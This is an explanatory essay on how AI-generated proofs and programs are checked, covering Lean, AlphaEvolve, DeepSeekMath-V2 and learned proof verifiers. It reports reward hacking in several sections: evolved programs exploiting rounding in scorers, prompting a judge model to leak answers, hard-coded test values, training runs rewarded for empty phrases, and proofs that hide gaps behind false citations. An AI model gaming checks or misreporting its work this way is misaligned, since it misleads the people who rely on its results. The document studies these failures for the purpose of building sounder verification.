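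*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes a programmer's search in April for faults that lean-zip's proofs had missed. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and then had Claude attack the code. Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of altered files to a target and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

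They did find two other faults. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header states how large its contents are, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the stated size first. None of lean-zip's theorems covered this part of the code.

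The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. When a program creates an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, where the extra 24 are for bookkeeping. The sum is stored in 64 bits, so it wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23, and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

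This fault did not let anyone prove a false theorem, unlike the kernel fault behind the Collatz disproof. The theorem about lean-zip was still true of the program as written in Lean, but the running program also depended on C++ code that the theorem didn't cover. kirancodes compares this to an earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which random testing found bugs in the compiler's unverified parts but none in its verified optimization steps.

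Developers of verified software can choose to some extent what to trust. Lean's June 2026 slides give two examples. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to add privacy-protecting noise to data, has its own tool for turning Lean code into the code that runs, so its users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. For its cryptography library SymCrypt, Microsoft translates its engineers' Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, the tool Breitner used for con-ron, and verifies it there. In both cases, the guarantee about the code that runs still depends on at least one program that has not been proved correct.

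### Evolving programs against a score

Most software has no formal specification, and developers rely on tests. A strong generator can pass a fixed set of tests without writing correct code. De Moura mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks. It could compile Linux, but it also contained hard-coded values that served only to pass the tests.

A scoring program is a kind of test that returns a number instead of a pass or fail, which helps when nobody knows the best possible answer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that uses such scores to improve programs. A user writes a first program and a scorer. Gemini models then rewrite the program in many ways, the scorer runs each version, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round.

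AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 used. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known answer to 23 of them and matched it on 36. The researchers usually had it evolve programs that *search* for an answer. A call to a language model is slow, but a search program that the model writes can try millions of candidates in a couple of minutes.

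AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. It took a few days, with some expert hints about what the answer might look like. An earlier team had found a set of 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but failed to find such a set in months of trying. A computer can easily check the result with certainty, because there are 227,920 ways to choose three of the points and the squared distances between grid points are whole numbers, which can be compared exactly.

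Other scorers had to use approximate arithmetic, and the search often exploited the approximation. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, describes an example from *math discovery at scale* in Tao (2025). The researchers wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers store most distances with small rounding errors, so the first scorer counted distances as equal if they were almost identical. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other corner almost equal. After the researchers changed the scorer to penalize very short sides, the system found polygons in which every corner is equally far from three others, but none in which every corner is equally far from four.

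Another problem is to find the largest sofa that fits around a corner in a hallway. A scorer that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would miss a sofa that passes through the wall between checks. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the hallway the whole time. With this stricter scorer, AlphaEvolve found a sofa whose area was within 0.02% of the largest possible. For a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

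Georgiev and colleagues saw enough of this behavior to call it a "cheating phenomenon". Tao concludes that designing a scorer that can't be exploited takes considerable human effort, and recommends exact arithmetic or, failing that, assuming the worst about every rounding error. Expert mathematicians wrote the scorers as conventional programs with fixed rules, and some were still unsound. The check on the grid points was reliable because it was exact and covered every case.

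A cheap language model inside the scoring process was even easier to exploit. In one experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking a model yes-or-no questions about it. The highest-scoring programs asked in ways that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then replaced any answer other than "yes" or "no" with "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still often answered wrongly.

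A scorer can also be accurate but cover too few cases. The tiling problem from the 2025 IMO asks for the fewest tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid. The researchers scored programs on several grids whose side lengths were perfect squares, like 2025 = 45², and AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those sizes. Its results were inconsistent for other sizes, which had not counted toward the score.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, also recommends keeping the scoring code where the model can't see it, rejecting programs that change anything outside the part they are allowed to edit, and testing the highest-scoring programs on new data. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer in advance. These precautions resemble the fixed rules that developers added around Lean's kernel, but they make cheating harder without ruling it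 out.

When a proof is possible, it can replace the scorer's evidence with a guarantee. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a pattern in three dimensions that worked for every case tried. Gemini Deep Think, a model for long reasoning, then wrote a proof that the pattern always works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

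### Who writes the specification?

As AI takes over more of the programming, people spend more of their time saying what the program should do. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes an extreme case at StrongDM, a security software company. People there write specifications and choose test scenarios, but no person writes or reviews the code.

Setup time varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of expert users of the same system, found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw what the system did with their first version. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also makes the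 mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

Language models can write specifications too, but measuring how well they do it is difficult. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used the 164 tasks in HumanEval. One task is to sort every third item of a list and leave the rest alone, so that [9, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3] becomes [3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9]. Their specification has three parts:

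1. The output contains the same items as the input.
2. The items in the other positions haven't moved.
3. The items in every third position are in increasing order.

Without the first part, [0, 1, 2, 0, 5, 6, 0] would also be an acceptable answer.

The researchers tested each model's specifications on examples. A model had to prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the specification allowed the correct input-output pairs, about 756 per task. The specification failed if the model could prove that it allowed any of ten wrong pairs per task, which came from deliberately broken programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 passing specifications (28%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with two.

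These very low scores underestimate the specifications, because a good specification could fail if the model was bad at proofs. Experts had also written specifications for all 164 tasks, which took several weeks in total, and the best model could prove all the correct examples for only 50 of them. Some loose specifications may also have passed, because the researchers didn't require a proof when the model judged that a specification ruled out a wrong answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better, at least on the proofs.

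As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the task above, the slow program could copy out every third item, sort the copies and put them back. A model would then write a faster program and prove that the two always agree. People can run a slow program and see what it does, which is harder with a list of logical conditions. Yang and colleagues prefer specifications that don't depend on any particular program, because a program includes details that the user may not care about. For example, a program that finds the shortest route between two cities returns one route even if several are equally short, and a faster program that chose a different one would fail the comparison.

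Neither approach identifies which parts of a system need a specification. Yang and colleagues gave the models a description of each function and asked for a specification of it. In lean-zip, the archive code crashed on a false header because nobody had asked for a theorem about that code.

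## DeepSeekMath-V2 and other learned verifiers of proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language. No conventional program can decide whether such a proof is correct, but a learned verifier can try. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses learned verifiers where the Lean provers use a proof kernel, so it is a good test of whether verifiers will come to be learned, as generators already are.

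Developers had mostly trained earlier models on problems with known numerical answers and rewarded them for matching those answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and that many theorems have no final answer to compare. Models trained this way also often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

### Training the verifier

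The team collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems that ask for a proof, had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete, rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The team then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

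1 − |s′ − s|

An exact match earns 1, and a score that is off by half a point earns 0.5.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the score with an error that isn't there. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score backed by invented faults earned little.

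On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier rated that quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rewards.

### A generator that grades itself

The generator writes a proof and then assesses it in the same format as the verifier. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score, and m the grade for the quality of the self-assessment. The generator's reward is

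R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

provided the output has the right format. With a well-argued self-assessment (m = 1), this gives:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Shao and colleagues added a reward for accurate self-assessment because the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. When a proof has failed, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for reporting the failure and nothing for calling the proof correct.

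The formula has no term for whether the proof is correct, so a wrong proof that the verifier accepts earns the full reward of 1 if the generator also calls it correct. In Lean, a generator can earn an undeserved reward only if the theorem is stated wrongly or the checker has a bug.

The team kept retraining the verifier on new proofs so that it could keep up as the generator improved, and they used more computation to label those proofs. They ran the verifier many times on each proof. When an analysis reported a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier voted on whether the analysis was valid. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were voted valid, the proof got that score. If the votes confirmed no faults, it got 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling, and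 Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

This loop fails when every run misses an error in a proof. The procedure then labels the proof as correct, and the next verifier trains on that label.

### Contest results and who judged them

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and produced 64 analyses of each. It rewrote the best proofs using the criticisms in their analyses, then repeated the process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

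With this method, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four of six and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts recruited by the team, not the contests' official graders, graded these proofs. Other results in the paper are weaker evidence. For example, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-level problems, but the judge was the final version of the verifier it had trained against.

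The OpenAI and Google DeepMind models also solved five of the 2025 problems, each scoring 35 of 42 points. According to Liu, former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the IMO officially certified Google DeepMind's. In all three cases, people made the final decision on the proofs.

These scores are no longer the best, since official graders gave Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. The problems change each year, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but none of the 2025 systems solved all six problems. Contests have also become less informative about verifiers, because experts know the solutions and can grade a handful of proofs in a day. A learned verifier would be more useful on open problems, whose solutions nobody knows.

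### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues tried this on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open in the online catalog (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). They used Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Its learned verifier passed answers to 212 problems. A group of mathematicians, mostly working outside their specialties, quickly narrowed these to 27, which experts then examined closely.

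| Result of human review | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended version of the question | 50 |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

The verifier had accepted all 200 of the answers that people could grade, but 137 of them (68.5%) were wrong. If each problem counts as one candidate, at most 625 candidates were wrong, made up of these 137 and the 488 that the verifier didn't accept. Its false-accept rate was therefore high, at least 22%. The rate for individual drafts may be lower, because Aletheia revises its drafts before returning an answer. In DeepMind's later Lean search on 353 Erdős problems, an invalid proof could pass only by exploiting a fault in the checker.

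Lean would not have prevented the other 50 failures. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on the catalog's website, so it often used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term, such as the wrong one of two operations called "convolution". Some questions were also misstated in the catalog or in Erdős's own writing. Aletheia solved problem 75 exactly as one of his papers stated it, and experts then explained that he had misstated his question there.

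Of the 13 useful answers, two fully solved a problem, apparently for the first time, and three solved part of one. In three others, Aletheia independently found a solution that was already in the literature, and in the last five it located a published one. Searching the literature for earlier solutions took the researchers more time than any other step and reduced their count of new results from nine to five. Their experts thought none of the five would justify a research paper. Neither kind of verifier tests whether a result is new or interesting.

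Still, the learned verifier needed no formal statements, so it could cover all 700 problems, and it spared people from reading answers to 488 of them. Feng and colleagues also point out that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, which limits the results that a Lean prover can build on.

A newer test indicates that formal checking provides more certainty but less coverage. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* required a proof or disproof in Lean for each of 68 open problems, selected for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and four other AI systems resolved none. Nobody had to read dozens of wrong proofs to get these scores, so the researchers could report failures as easily as successes.

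### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved in their own work but not yet published. In February 2026, the organizers released the first ten problems with encrypted answers. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the organizers wanted to test the last stage of research, when the question is clear and only a proof is missing.

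The first batch was informal, and the organizers didn't grade it. Liu reports that experts considered about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. But people did part of the verifier's job for some of OpenAI's solutions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts.

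For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran four systems themselves. They sent each of the 39 solutions to two or three specialists, who did not know which system had written it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one system solved each of seven problems with no more than minor errors. A common fault was to handle the routine steps in meticulous detail but pass over the hardest one, calling it a "standard argument" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Such a proof looks careful for most of its length, so the gap is probably hard for a learned verifier to detect too, whereas in Lean the missing step would appear as an explicit placeholder, `sorry`.

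Five systems took part in the third batch in October, each with 24 hours and no human help. The scores below are from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the base models are as listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Main models | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
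| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

The organizers scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof. This rewards a system for recognizing that its attempt has failed. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined five problems and answered five, three of them correctly. Every proof that Humanize submitted had major errors.

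More computation helped but was expensive. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several public models many times, cost $1,888 for the batch, while querying GPT-6 Astra once per problem cost $36 in total. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that in the second batch the system solved six problems at about $350 each, while GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine on which the two could be compared, at about $12 each.

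First Proof needed thirty experts, who met for two days, to establish the October scores. The developers of another system later ran it on the same ten problems and had a language model grade the results against the published answers. They say this grading compared statements and did not review the proofs.

### How easily a judge can be fooled

Researchers have also tested learned verifiers directly, sometimes on much easier tasks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge received the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response agreed with it.

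The study began with a failed training run. A model trained against such a judge had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept rewarding. The researchers then gave various judges ten responses with no content, including a colon and a blank space. This table gives the share that each judge accepted on a set of questions from many subjects:

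| Judge | Average of the ten | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the results after the researchers added 20,000 examples to the judge's training data, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labeled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among these examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. It also agreed with human graders about as well as any judge they tested.

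The table partly supports the idea that error rates fall as models improve. The strongest general models were wrong about 1% of the time, and retraining nearly eliminated the problem. All these judges are also old by now. But size alone didn't help, since the larger Qwen and LLaMA models did worse than the smaller ones. On a different set of questions, o1 still accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. A judge that resists empty phrases may also have other weaknesses, which a generator trained against it would be rewarded for exploiting.

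### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

Better generators can also raise a verifier's error rate. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models both as generators and as verifiers, on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without giving the verifiers the correct answers.

As problems became harder, the verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught did not change predictably. That share depended mainly on the generator and was lower for stronger generators. A false-accept rate measured on one generator's output can therefore underestimate the rate for a stronger successor.

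Models that were better at solving problems were generally better verifiers too, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On easy problems, the difference was small. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with problem-solving ability, and on hard ones it improved only above some threshold of ability. In some cases GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, because neither helped much. Zhou and colleagues conclude that using a bigger verifier isn't enough to solve the problem in such cases.

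The argument that verifiers will improve with scale is therefore incomplete. They do improve, but their false-accept rate falls only if they improve faster than the mistakes become harder to find. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether that is happening now.

### Finding a fault and confirming it

Changing a verifier's design may help more than using a bigger model. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. Its system, OSVerify, splits a proof into halves, then quarters and so on, and has a model look for possible errors in each piece as well as in the whole proof. A second model examines each suspected error and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. If the second model is confident enough that any one error is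 substantial, OSVerify rejects the proof. DeepSeek's meta-verifier similarly separates confirming errors from finding them.

The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. They then compared methods at settings where each rejected no more than 5% of the correct proofs. This table gives the false-accept rates:

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
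|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify, second model trained for the task | 10% | 17% | 38% |

An entry of 100% means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. Voting helped at first, but adding votes beyond some number helped little, presumably because repeated judgments by one model miss the same errors.

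These rates are far too high for the verifiers to certify a result, but the verifiers can still save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose one proof in a hundred is correct. Without a verifier, experts read 100 proofs for each correct one they find. At the rates in the last column, they would read about 68 if a vote screened the proofs first, and about 40 if the best version of OSVerify did. Nie and colleagues intend the system for this kind of screening and leave the final decision to experts.

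With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in research papers, including all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. OpenAI's own models had missed these errors. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that experts confirmed them and that the papers' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error that affected three places in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, and suggested fixes. The draft had already passed 12 rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models. These results are good evidence that the design works.

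Nobody can yet measure whether a learned verifier is good enough for the hardest problems, where a tolerable false-accept rate may be 1 in 100,000. The First Proof test set in the table has only 59 wrong proofs, so a verifier that rejected all of them could still have a false-accept rate of about 5%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to see the verifier reject every one of about 300,000 reliably labeled wrong proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a more carefully labeled test from the second batch's referee reports, but only 16 proofs remained after it discarded one system's output and the cases where referees disagreed.

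### A theory of learned verifiers

Lean's newest kernels have a mathematical proof of soundness. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be proved about a verifier that learns. In its model, the verifier reads a proof one step at a time and accepts or rejects each step. An expert then identifies the first wrong step, if there is one, and the verifier learns from this. The paper proves separate limits on how many soundness mistakes (accepting wrong steps) and completeness mistakes (rejecting correct steps) the verifier can ever make, whatever proofs it receives. These limits therefore still hold if the generator adapts to the verifier.

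Avoiding soundness mistakes can force a verifier to make many completeness mistakes. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 kinds of step is invalid, and the verifier has to learn which. If it may never accept an invalid step, it must reject every kind it hasn't seen before, which could mean 999 wrong rejections. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until an expert corrects it, and then it knows which kind is invalid. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some sets of possible rules, allowing one more soundness mistake can prevent any number of completeness mistakes. They also define a quantity that gives the best achievable combination of the two kinds of mistake for any set of rules.

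They then show how a good verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one. Suppose a generator produces a correct next step one time in ten, and a proof takes 20 steps. Without a verifier, it would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 50 tries at each step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If the verifier makes soundness mistakes, accepting 1% of wrong steps, the success rate drops to about 17%, because a wrong step can enter the proof at any of 20 points. False rejections only lead to extra tries, so Balcan and colleagues put more weight on limiting soundness mistakes.

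The theory assumes that the correct standard for judging steps belongs to a known set of possible rules, and that the expert is always right. Both assumptions may be roughly true for competition problems, but nobody can confirm the first for a language model that judges research mathematics. The theory's basic model also tests only whether each step is valid, so a generator could produce valid steps forever without getting closer to the theorem. A verifier that must be perfectly sound from the start may also need an impractical number of examples. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this number can grow in proportion to the number of possible rules.

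So a learned verifier can in principle have a guarantee, but of a different kind from con-leche's. Con-leche's theorem rules out false accepts on any input, while the learning theory permits a limited number of them and doesn't identify which acceptances are false.

### Learned judges of Lean statements

Learned and fixed verifiers can also divide the work. Lean can check the proof, while a learned judge compares the Lean statement with the English original. Jiang and colleagues describe one such judge, FormalAlign, which scores how well a formal statement matches its source. They note that its score may reduce human review but does not establish that the two statements mean the same thing.

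An imperfect verifier is better suited to this job than to judging whole proofs. It checks one statement per problem instead of thousands of candidate proofs, so it has fewer chances to let an error through. If the developers fix the statement before the search begins, the generator also can't adapt it to the verifier's weaknesses. It can if the same system writes the statement and is rewarded for getting it accepted.

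A related method works for proofs that aren't written in Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a format between ordinary prose and formal proof that puts the theorem in its own block. A model can compare that block with the original problem without reading the whole proof. This check might have caught some of Aletheia's 50 answers to unintended questions, though a model that confuses two meanings of "convolution" when solving a problem could confuse them again when comparing the statements.

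### Models that write their own checks

The other mixture uses a language model to write a conventional program. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, gave a model examples of outputs labeled right or wrong and had it write a few short Python functions that together predict the labels. The functions test properties such as an output's structure or consistency. The system finds cases that the functions get wrong, then prompts the model to identify what is missing or too strict and revise the functions. After 20 rounds it keeps the best set, which had between one and six functions in every experiment.

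The researchers measured these sets of checks with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the checks accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. On a task that required a series of calls to software functions, GPT-5.4's first set scored 30.1 and its revised set scored 85.1. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, its score rose from 38.8 to 80.1. The researchers tuned the system for each task and reported the best run, so these figures are probably optimistic.

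The finished functions are fixed, quick to run and short enough to read, so they are checkers rather than learned verifiers. But they are not sound, because the model inferred them from examples and not from a specification. GPT-5.4 developed its checks for function calls on outputs from GPT-4.1. On outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, those checks scored 49.7, no better than before the revisions. The checks that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the same task did better, though their score fell from 96.4 to 74.3.

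## Whether checkers are an exception to the bitter lesson

Neural networks now do most of the searching for proofs and programs, but where a problem has a good formal statement, a conventional program still decides whether the answer is correct. There are three ways to reconcile this with the bitter lesson. Checkers may be an exception, a case of hand-built knowledge that has lasted, and AI will then keep needing both learned and hand-built parts. They may not be an exception, because the lesson concerns methods for finding answers and a checker only defines what counts as a correct answer. Or they may be temporary, since most tasks have no formal statement and only a learned verifier can judge them.

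### Hybrid systems

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for hybrid designs, which combine neural networks with explicit rules of reasoning, and reject the view that scaling up networks is enough. Their examples include AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and ChatGPT's extension for Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored facts and formulas. ChatGPT alone might get the distance from Chicago to Tokyo wrong. With the extension, it translates the question into a formal query, and Wolfram Alpha looks up the answer.

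Part of their argument is out of date. They cite 2025 studies in which language models failed at multi-step reasoning, and infer that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable". Nemotron 3 Ultra has since reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad without any external tools. Their point about guarantees has held up better. A network computes probabilities over possible outputs, so it may produce one that breaks a rule. More training can make such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

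Belle and Marcus draw a broader conclusion than their two mathematical examples support. DeepMind has since shown that a general model in a simple loop can do the job of AlphaProof's tree search, and general models can solve olympiad geometry without a deduction engine. Lean's kernel is the hand-built part still in use. Belle and Marcus also define their field so broadly that it is hard to think of a counterexample. They place AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, close to the field because its designers built in geometric constraints, and they leave open whether a model that runs Python code belongs to it.

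Rule-based search can still be useful. In *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026) had a language model study 11,725 theorems from the standard library of the proof assistant Rocq and turn the strategies in their proofs into reusable tactics. One tactic tries induction on whatever list or number is in the goal, simplifies the result, and looks for an equality that finishes the proof. With these tactics, the conventional prover CoqHammer proved 24% more theorems from four other projects. With the improved prover, Claude Code proved 10% more theorems and used 11% fewer tokens. The hybrid succeeded, but a language model wrote the new rules, so the result gives little evidence about knowledge that people build in by hand.

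### The rules of Go

A program that learns to play Go needs some way to determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the rules of each game it played. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the few other things DeepMind built in, such as a network structure that matched the grid of the board and a rule that counted overlong chess games as draws. AlphaZero had no opening book, table of solved endgames or human-tuned formula for judging positions, all of which the champion chess program Stockfish had. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

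Chess programs that relied on hand-built knowledge of how to play lost out, but the rules of chess were still written by hand. This is what we would expect if the bitter lesson applies to finding good moves but not to defining what counts as a win. On this view, a proof kernel is like the rules of chess because it defines what counts as a proof.

DeepMind's next system, MuZero, seems at first to contradict this, because it planned its moves without being given the rules. When AlphaZero searched possible continuations, it used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves there, and recognize the end of the game. MuZero used a neural network for all three tasks, as described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019).

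| Task | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the position after an imagined move | Rules | Learned model |
| Excluding illegal moves from imagined positions | Rules | Learned model |
| Recognizing the end of an imagined game | Rules | Learned model |
| Excluding illegal moves from the actual position | Rules | Rules |
| Deciding who won the actual game | Rules | Rules |

MuZero's network turns the board into a set of numbers. It then predicts how a move would change those numbers, who is likely to win, and which move to consider next. It could in principle predict an illegal move, but it quickly learns not to, because such moves never occur in its training games. The search can continue past the end of a game, and the network learns to keep predicting the same result there.

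MuZero searched for good moves without using the rules of the game, and it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. But it learned from games in which the rules limited its moves and determined the winner. If a network had also decided who won, training could have led MuZero toward positions that the network wrongly counted as wins.

In Go, MuZero's learned model remained as useful as the exact rules even when the program searched for 100 times longer than in training. But in Atari video games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

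In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton himself groups Lean with the rules of games, as cases where the effect of each move is already known.

The comparison with Go isn't exact. The rules of Go define the game completely, so a program that applies them correctly can't be wrong about who won. Lean's rules don't define mathematics in that way, since mathematicians judged proofs for centuries without them. The question people care about is usually in English, and Lean's kernel defines success only for the formal version.

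The argument could also become circular, since one could call any hand-built part that survives a "definition" and any part that disappears a "method". To avoid this, one has to sort the parts in advance by what they do. For example, AlphaGeometry's engine both searched and checked, so this view predicts that learning could take over the searching but not the checking. The view would be doubtful if developers replaced a sound checker with a learned verifier on a task with a good formal statement and got more reliable results. Even if the view is right, it implies only that the bitter lesson is no reason to expect checkers to disappear, and gives no positive reason to expect them to last.

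### Checkers as a stage

Nobody has a formal specification for a good legal brief, a helpful answer or most software. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* observes that proof checking works on programming tasks designed for it, mostly single functions with existing specifications. It leaves open whether the method extends to real software with many files. Learned verifiers can already judge work that has no specification, though imperfectly. If they keep improving, building a separate checker by hand for the few tasks that allow one may come to seem pointless.

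*Can Neural Systems Grow Symbolic Rules?* predicts more generally that networks will discover and refine symbolic methods, eventually "compiling" them into themselves so that they no longer need a separate module. But a network that had absorbed Lean's rules would still need a measured error rate or a proof of its own correctness. It would also use far more computation than con-leche, which checks Lean's whole mathematical library in under two minutes. The bitter lesson favors methods that make good use of computation, and using more of it for a job that a small program already does exactly has no obvious benefit.

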